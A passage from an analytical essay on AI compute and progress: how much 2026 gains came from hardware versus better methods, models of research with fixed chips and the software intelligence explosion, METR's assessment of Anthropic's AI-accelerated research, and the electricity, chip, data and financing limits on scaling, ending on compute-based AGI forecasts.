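- At the rate of the 2020 law, GPT-6.2 would have needed about 17 times GPT-4.5's compute, or 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
- At the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, it would have needed more than 2,000 times as much, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second figure is far beyond the capacity of any existing computer. Even the first is more than three times the size of a run that Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 he did not expect before 2027. Better methods and data therefore almost certainly caused part of the fall, and may have caused most of it. The calculation does not show whether OpenAI's runs grew in 2026, or by how much.

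Anthropic's disclosure supports the same conclusion, since most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP while its models' loss was falling faster than before. According to 机器之心, Kaplan now considers a model's loss a much better guide to its ability than total training compute.

Microsoft has shown how outsiders could better judge whether more computing power still improves models. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way. If each company also published the FLOP it used, the difference would show how much compute one company's methods saved over the other's. A series of such pairs, with the compute for reinforcement learning listed separately, would let outsiders estimate how much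 hardware contributed to models' ability in 2026.

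## Whether research can advance without more hardware

Even if better methods and data caused much of the fall in loss in 2026, AI might not keep improving on the chips developers already own, because researchers also use chips to find better methods. If they need many chips for this, hardware is partly responsible even for progress that comes from better methods.

A developer whose stock of chips stopped growing would still make discoveries, but it is much less clear whether it would make them at the present rate, or whether AI systems that do research could raise that rate without more chips. People who expect AI to raise it speak of a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone produces several years of progress in one year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wild disagreement among experts about this idea. Most accept that AI will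 speed up research, but some expect a shortage of compute, or of ideas that are still easy to find, to keep the gains from compounding.

### Why ideas need chips

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a network or its training text will help, so they usually train one small model with the change and one without it, and compare them. Changes that help then need tests on larger models, because some gains shrink as models grow and others appear only in large models.

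Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a transformer needs when it relates each token to earlier ones. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became very valuable once models were large enough to run short of memory, and models such as Google's PaLM used it. A laboratory with only small computers could have come up with the same method in 2019 and reasonably abandoned it.

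The way developers use their chips suggests that testing ideas matters a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went into the final runs of released models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The rest covers any training that did not end up in a released model, including whole models that a company abandoned, so not all of it went to testing ideas. Still, OpenAI could have made its final runs several times larger by cutting experiments, and chose not to. Chinese companies have far fewer chips and seem to make the same choice.

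### Trading researchers for chips

Economists describe research as something like a factory with two inputs. Labour is the work of having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute runs the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

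pace of progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its present level, so today's pace is 1. If AI did ten times as much research work on the same chips, the pace would be

10^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 3.5

With ten times the research compute and the same labour, progress would be 2.8 times as fast. A developer would need about 66 times as much labour to make progress ten times as fast through labour alone. METR (2026) guesses in a July note that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. The formula gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

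"Ten times the labour" means the same staff working ten times as fast, not ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speedup would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because they would partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect, which economists call stepping on toes, in its model of AI research.

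The exponents are guesses, but they can be roughly checked against spending. Under such a formula, a company that uses its budget well spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's exponent were one third, ten times the labour would raise the pace only 2.2-fold.

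The shape of the formula matters more than the exponents. When two inputs are multiplied together, enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other, so a thousand times the labour would make research 45 times as fast on the same chips. That is hard to believe if researchers have to wait for results before they know what to try next. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use about σ% more chips per researcher. The formula above is the case where σ is 1. For other values, the standard version is

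pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × research compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With research compute held at its present level, this gives:

| σ | How well labour replaces chips | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Easily | 4.8 | 318 | None |
| 1 | Moderately | 3.5 | 45 | None |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

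When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the pace with ten times the labour is 1 ÷ (0.055 + 0.45), or 1.98. Unlimited labour would reduce the first term to zero, which would raise the pace to 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.22. In the bottom row, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both labour and computing power. If a company starts with the two in balance, extra researchers have no computing power to test their ideas.

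The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about very capable AI, because the formula counts only the quantity of labour, while a better researcher chooses better experiments and learns more from each. Cunningham and colleagues say the right formula is not obvious because it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how people and AI systems differ, neither of which researchers understand well.

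### Which model fits the evidence

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ for leading AI companies. It used changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per researcher, one can seemingly replace the other.

In their baseline model, which measures research compute in FLOP, they find that compute and labour are strong substitutes. If that is right, AI researchers could greatly speed up progress with the chips they already have. Their second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its estimate of σ is close to zero. In that case, more labour would add almost no progress without more chips.

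The results can differ this much because research compute and the largest models grew together. If a company has ten times as many chips as before but each useful experiment has also become ten times as large, it can run only as many experiments as it used to, even though it seems to have moved heavily towards hardware. Whether it has replaced labour with chips depends on how large an experiment has to be, which the spending data don't show. Whitfill and Wu also had poor data on wages and research compute, which companies rarely publish. Both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

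Some ideas, such as multi-query attention, needed large tests, while others, such as layer normalisation, did not. The true value of σ therefore probably varies between kinds of research, and could fall as a developer uses up the ideas that need only small tests.

A controlled experiment would provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and research compute and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest using AI systems as the labour. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would still help because nobody outside the companies has them now.

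### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Better methods produce a more capable model, and a more capable model helps researchers find better methods. They multiply the strengths of three links in this loop:

- **From research to methods.** They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes methods about 1% more efficient. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the number of chips.
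- **From methods to capability.** A tenfold gain in effective compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points. In the natural logarithms that the calculation uses, this is a slope of 6.5.
- **From capability back to research.** This is the effect of one more ECI point on research productivity, and it is the hardest to measure.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the third link has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on what companies report about their engineers. At that level, a 1% improvement in methods leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and the effect fades out. They think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

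The first link rests on data from years when chips roughly tripled annually, so it doesn't show what research achieves when chips increase more slowly or not at all. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the third link to weaken if labour increases while research compute stays the same.

AI may also speed up some parts of the work far more than others. Suppose that training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI cuts the amount for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which the parts that are easy to check improve quickly and progress then stalls until something improves the rest. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's rated speed can become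 at most twice as fast on that chip.

### Correcting for methods that depend on scale

The threshold also depends on how fast methods are improving, which is hard to measure when the size of an improvement depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found compute savings of this kind for the transformer, and such savings would stop growing on fixed hardware.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But they benefited from the larger run. If the company tests them at the old size of 10²⁵ FLOP, they might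 only match what the old methods would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a 2.5-fold gain on fixed hardware.

Compute grows for only one year in this comparison, so its growth can't make the gain look much larger than it is. The hundredfold distortions come from comparing designs many years apart, which Davidson guesses companies don't do when they measure their progress. He asks them to publish the figures that would confirm this.

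On a log scale, the correction in his example lowers the first of Cunningham and colleagues' three links by about a quarter. Whether that counts as small depends on how close the loop is to sustaining itself, and the published estimates disagree about that far more than Davidson's correction would change it. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how much more efficient methods become each year. If research effort still triples, each implies a different threshold:

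| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at small scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Pretraining, at frontier scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Pretraining, the 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 15% |
| All of training, including post-training (a 2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 7% |

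The measured 9% is far too low if the first row is right, but if the last row is right, it is already enough, and progress could accelerate on fixed hardware today. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from comparisons like the one in his example. Applying his one-quarter reduction to the tenfold estimate would raise its threshold from 7% to nearly 10%, just above the measured figure. His correction could therefore change the answer in the only case close to the threshold, but a difference of one percentage point is too small to take seriously here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the uncertainty in some of these estimates at close to a factor of ten.

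### Anthropic's faster year

The best evidence about a real company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews with staff. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range: 1.5–2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

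METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the bulk of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR has two other reservations. The speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. The acceleration may also have begun simply because Anthropic was late to scale up reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests. METR itself thinks other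 causes played a large part in late 2025.

If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods, and only the improvement in methods has sped up. If each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total growth. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, with an exponent of 0.5 each. With research compute unchanged, labour must therefore rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times. A year of faster progress has also used up more of the easy discoveries, so she puts the present requirement at perhaps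 ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption that research compute stayed on its old path. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more useful, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase research compute by a factor of K too. In that case

pace = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

and on a log scale, AI supplies 55% of the gain and the added compute 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration drops from 80% to 55% of 80%, or 44%. Without the additional research compute, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.6 times its old pace, not twice.

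Tadepalli's account also requires a smaller gain in researchers' productivity. If research compute grew in step with labour, making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast would take only 2 to 3 times as much of each, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. The staff's estimate of 12 would then look much too high, as people's estimates of their own productivity often are.

The reply depends on a fact that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check. METR's published conclusion rules out faster growth in training compute, but that may not include compute used for experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is plenty of money for more experiments. But steady fourfold annual growth would have contributed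 just as much to progress before October 2025, so it can't explain why progress then sped up. Compute could explain the change only if research compute started to grow faster or took a larger share of the total. The spending figures also include the cost of serving customers, which uses chips that could otherwise go to research. If Anthropic could get additional research compute only at a rising price, it probably bought less than Tadepalli's formula recommends.

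Even if Tadepalli is right about the amounts, AI may not deserve less credit. On his account, Anthropic added the chips because AI had made them more useful, so without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments. The division between labour and chips matters more for policy. Tadepalli concludes from his model that a limit on research compute would slow AI development considerably, and this holds whichever input gets the credit.

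METR's finding that experiments face no bottleneck is compatible with this. A company that quadruples its spending on compute every year is unlikely to run short, and its experience is little evidence about a company whose compute could not grow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute. Monthly figures going back before October 2025 would show whether experiments took a growing share.

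### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a rare example of research in which the hardware for each training run stays the same. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until it reaches a fixed loss, and the fastest time wins. The first entry took 45 minutes. After 82 successive improvements, the time had fallen 33-fold, to under a minute and a half.

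Karpathy's 600-fold reduction in the cost of a GPT-2-level model came from both better chips and better methods. The contest excludes better chips, so it shows that people can find large savings without them. Its 33-fold gain came from 82 steps averaging 4.4% each, and no single discovery accounts for most of it.

The rules fix the hardware for a run but not the number of runs. Entrants can try as many ideas as they can pay for, and failed attempts do not appear in the record. At $3 an hour for each H100, a run cost about $18 when the contest began and now costs about 55 cents. Each record makes the next experiment cheaper, and a fixed budget now buys 33 times as many runs as it did at the start. This is the strongest argument for rapid progress on fixed hardware, because better methods let researchers run more experiments on the same machines. The argument holds only while a test of constant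 size remains informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models as capable as the current best, they use up the savings by training better models.

The contest can't show whether small tests are enough. Some of its 82 steps are specific to one chip, one model size or one target loss, and may be useless elsewhere. Its best-known product is Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and others developed partly through the speedrun. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so an idea found with little computing power on very small models did carry over to a very large one. But Moonshot, which had a large cluster of chips, had to add a correction first, because in large runs with plain Muon some of the numbers inside the network grew out of control.

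### Chinese developers with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers must do research with less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls them "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of China's better-known developers, combined. Epoch AI expects that having less compute will make experiments harder as well as making final training runs smaller.

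Even so, Chinese developers are only months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

If Chinese developers had to discover everything for themselves, the gap should be much larger than it is. Under Greenblatt's formula, a developer with equal labour and a tenth of the research compute would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leaders' pace. If it started level with them, it would be more than 15 months behind after two years. Either research compute matters less than the formula implies, or Chinese developers get much of their progress from sources other than their own research.

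There is good evidence that a lab behind the leaders can advance without more hardware. It can read published papers and skip experiments that failed elsewhere. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is true, the Chinese models relied partly on American computing power.

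The controls also have gaps, so nobody knows exactly how little hardware these companies have. The companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before the rules tightened, and can use others in data centres outside China.

China's record is therefore good evidence that a developer can stay close to the frontier with much less hardware than the leaders, at least while there are leaders to learn from. It is weak evidence that the leaders could have advanced as fast with equally few chips. Moonshot's correction to Muon and DeepSeek's published work on reasoning models show that Chinese teams also develop their own methods, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to find ways to use less computing power. A clearer test would be whether a Chinese model could lead the field for some time in an area with no stronger American model to copy.

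## How far hardware can grow, and the forecasts built on it

Leading American developers sometimes run short of chips, but their supply has grown every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. If AGI needs a thousand times as much compute as today's models, reaching that level would take a little over four years at this rate, but 17 years if growth slowed to 50% a year. Forecasts of AGI based on compute therefore depend heavily on how long the present growth can last.

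### What has made training runs larger

A developer can train with more compute by spending more money or by getting more computation for each dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two rates implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a log scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from larger budgets and the rest from cheaper computation. The two rates cover slightly different years, but Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

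The same growth can be divided by what the money buys, which is more chips, faster chips and longer runs:

| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Number of chips in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6-fold |
| Total performance of those supercomputers | 2.5-fold |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre since August 2024 | about 3.3-fold |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4-fold |

The first two rates come from an Epoch AI study that Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarises. They imply that each chip became about 1.6 times faster a year. Combined with longer runs, a doubling of performance every nine months gives growth of only 3.5-fold a year. But Epoch AI finds that the largest sites have since grown faster, with the record for one data centre doubling every seven months since August 2024. With longer runs, that rate gives 4.6-fold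 growth a year, which is nearly the whole trend.

Longer runs will probably stop contributing soon. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training early and have more time, or start late and use better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, a run of L years is worth

L × g^(−L)

which is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, though its 90% range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. Better methods bring the limit closer. If they improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate in use, the best length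 would be under five months.

More money has also bought individual developers a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's computing power grew faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, still only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute.

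This cannot go on for long. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. After five years their share would be

20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

Once they held nearly everything, they could grow only as fast as the industry that supplies them.

### Electricity, chips, text and delay

In 2024, Epoch AI tried to work out the largest training run that would be technically possible by 2030. It considered four limits separately, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives these ranges:

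| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity for one campus of 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity for a network of sites, 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Its overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, with electricity the first limit that developers were likely to meet.

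A training run of that size would be 5,000 times larger than the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, calculating with shorter numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is delivering that much power to one place.

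The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. On that trend, the first five-gigawatt site would open in late 2028. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes an Epoch AI projection from April 2025 that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need nine gigawatts. The present trend would reach nine gigawatts about a year earlier.

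The electricity system as a whole is growing much more slowly. In its November 2026 outlook, which Asianet Newsable covers in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI accounts for three quarters of the increase, or around 44 gigawatts running continuously. OpenAI alone has forecast a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would use about a quarter of the projected AI increase three years before 2030. Either the agency's projection is too low or some of these plans will be delayed. The agency expects delays in connecting sites to the grid, and finds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

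Local opposition adds to the delays. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that the industry lost almost all of them. Companies can often build in another town, so the votes probably affect where and when data centres open more than how many there are. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a project that restarts elsewhere in 2027 will not be available to train models before 2029.

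Chip production is limited less by the processors themselves than by the supply of very fast memory and by advanced packaging, which mounts each processor beside stacks of that memory. Epoch AI named both as bottlenecks in 2024, and the International Energy Agency still lists both in 2026. According to the investment bank Jefferies, cited in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), three companies supply most of the world's memory, and shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen by about 30% this year.

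The shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then stay at that level, the total will reach about 150 million by the end of 2029. A nine-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 35% utilisation would need the equivalent of about 25 million H100s. One developer would have to devote a sixth of the world's AI chips to a single model, which would be extraordinary but physically possible.

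The data limit depends on how developers use text. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run on D tokens takes

6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

so 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP calls for about 820 trillion tokens. LeCun puts the text behind a current large model at 20 to 30 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, counting repeated text, images and video. The requirement falls well inside that range, but above the bottom of it. Developers who train smaller models on far more text per parameter, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, would need almost ten times as many tokens for the same compute. Reinforcement learning eases the problem because it uses compute without needing new web pages.

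Communication delay is the limit developers would reach last. In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text, and then the program adjusts the parameters. Each batch has to pass through every layer and back again, and the chips have to exchange results along the way. If the 820 trillion tokens are divided into batches of 100 million, training takes 8.2 million steps, and a nine-month run allows just under three seconds for each. Adding chips cannot shorten a step below the time signals take to travel. A developer can use larger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch barely improves the adjustment. By Epoch AI's estimate, communication delay would stop developers only when a run was at least 15 times the size of the one Epoch thought possible by 2030.

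### Who pays

Enough spending on power stations and factories would loosen all these limits, so hardware growth depends heavily on how long investors keep paying for it. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

The companies used to pay for this out of their own earnings. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses grew by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March, down from about $26 billion the year before.

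The companies have turned to outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England is concerned that the financing has become so interlinked that trouble at one company could spread to others.

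Anthropic's position shows how much hardware growth depends on AI companies' future sales. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) describes a filing in which the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They would be much easier to meet if revenue kept growing as it did over the previous year, when it rose twelvefold, but growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. In August, before the filing, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That still seems right for the next year or so, because many of the chips and buildings are already under contract.

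Fourfold annual growth in compute is much harder to sustain over a longer period. Epoch AI suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027. If performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, quadrupling compute each year requires investment to grow 2.7-fold a year. Investment would then reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is nearly a fifth of the world's current annual output, and only an economy that AI had already transformed could pay for it.

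Analysts cited by Vanguard expect spending to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The compute in each year's new chips would then grow only as fast as performance per dollar, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of 17 months. These forecasts may be too low, since the consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July. But fourfold growth would last until 2030 only if spending exceeded the forecasts by more each year. Finance therefore seems the limit most likely to end the present rate of growth, though a shortage of electricity or memory may delay particular projects first.

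### The 2024 projection two years on

Epoch AI assumed in its projection that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep growing fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that rate gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The record since then is less clear. In mid-2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest known, but on the trend the largest run would be almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now. An undisclosed run of that size may exist, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that at least one leading company did not need one for most of its 2026 releases. If no run has exceeded Grok 4's, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

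Data centres are closer to schedule than the models trained in them. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 35% of its rated speed for nine months, it could supply about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 20 times what Grok 4 used, though several companies share it. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a site with the necessary 25 million H100-equivalents would open in early 2029. The plans Epoch AI has found so far imply slower growth, with Meta's Hyperion site reaching 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, a site with 25 million would not open until mid-2030, too late to finish a nine-month run that year, so a developer would have to connect several sites.

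Epoch AI said it was estimating what would be feasible, and that developers might not choose to do it. That qualification mattered a great deal, because although the hundreds of billions of dollars of investment it considered necessary have already arrived, developers have spread the compute over reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers instead of putting as much as possible into one model. Hardware has kept closer to the projection than single-run compute has, so a forecaster who watched only the largest known run could easily conclude that growth had stopped.

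### The forecast that growth was about to end

Lohn and Musser looked at the same trend in January 2022, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and judged that it had a few years left at most. Their calculation extended the doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5-fold a year, and priced it at Google's rates for renting its own chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. The cost of the largest model then passes a series of well-known projects:

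| Date on the trend line | Cost of training one model |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, a year of the Apollo programme as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | The entire US gross domestic product |

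Even if chips became cheaper, with compute per dollar doubling every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also compared the trend with the supply of chips. If the trend had continued, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. If their chip count had been off by a factor of ten, that date would have moved by only one year.

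They were right that this growth could not continue. GPT-3 was already below the trend line, GPT-4 used about an eightieth of the compute that the line implied for March 2023, and Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that implied for July 2025. They also estimated that a hypothetical model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.

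But the slower growth that followed was still fivefold a year, far faster than most readers would expect after a warning that growth was unsustainable. Two of Lohn and Musser's reasons for pessimism have not held up well. They wrote that managing traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. One of the largest models at the time had used 4,480 chips, and a year later GPT-4 used around 25,000. They also wrote that compute per dollar was improving slowly, but since 2023 it has doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in their most optimistic case.

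They concluded that progress would have to depend more on better methods and less on compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on hardware. The gains from post-training support their conclusion about methods, but their advice on spending looks weaker because the companies that outspent their rivals on hardware have stayed ahead. They reasoned that compute would soon matter less because this rate of growth had to end, but growth can slow from 11.5-fold to fivefold and still drive most of the change.

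### Turning compute into a date for AGI

If compute grows at a predictable rate and AGI needs a known amount, the date follows by division. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, built the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. It is called biological anchors because it takes the amount of compute from biology. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, sets out the method, which has four inputs:

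1. **The compute requirement.** Nobody knows how much training AGI needs, so Cotra used several guesses. Most start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in how long a task the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The highest counts all the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals during evolution. She gave each guess a weight and combined them.
2. **Hardware prices.** The compute that a dollar buys rises each year.
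3. **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods reduce the requirement. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can improve a narrow task with a clear score more easily.
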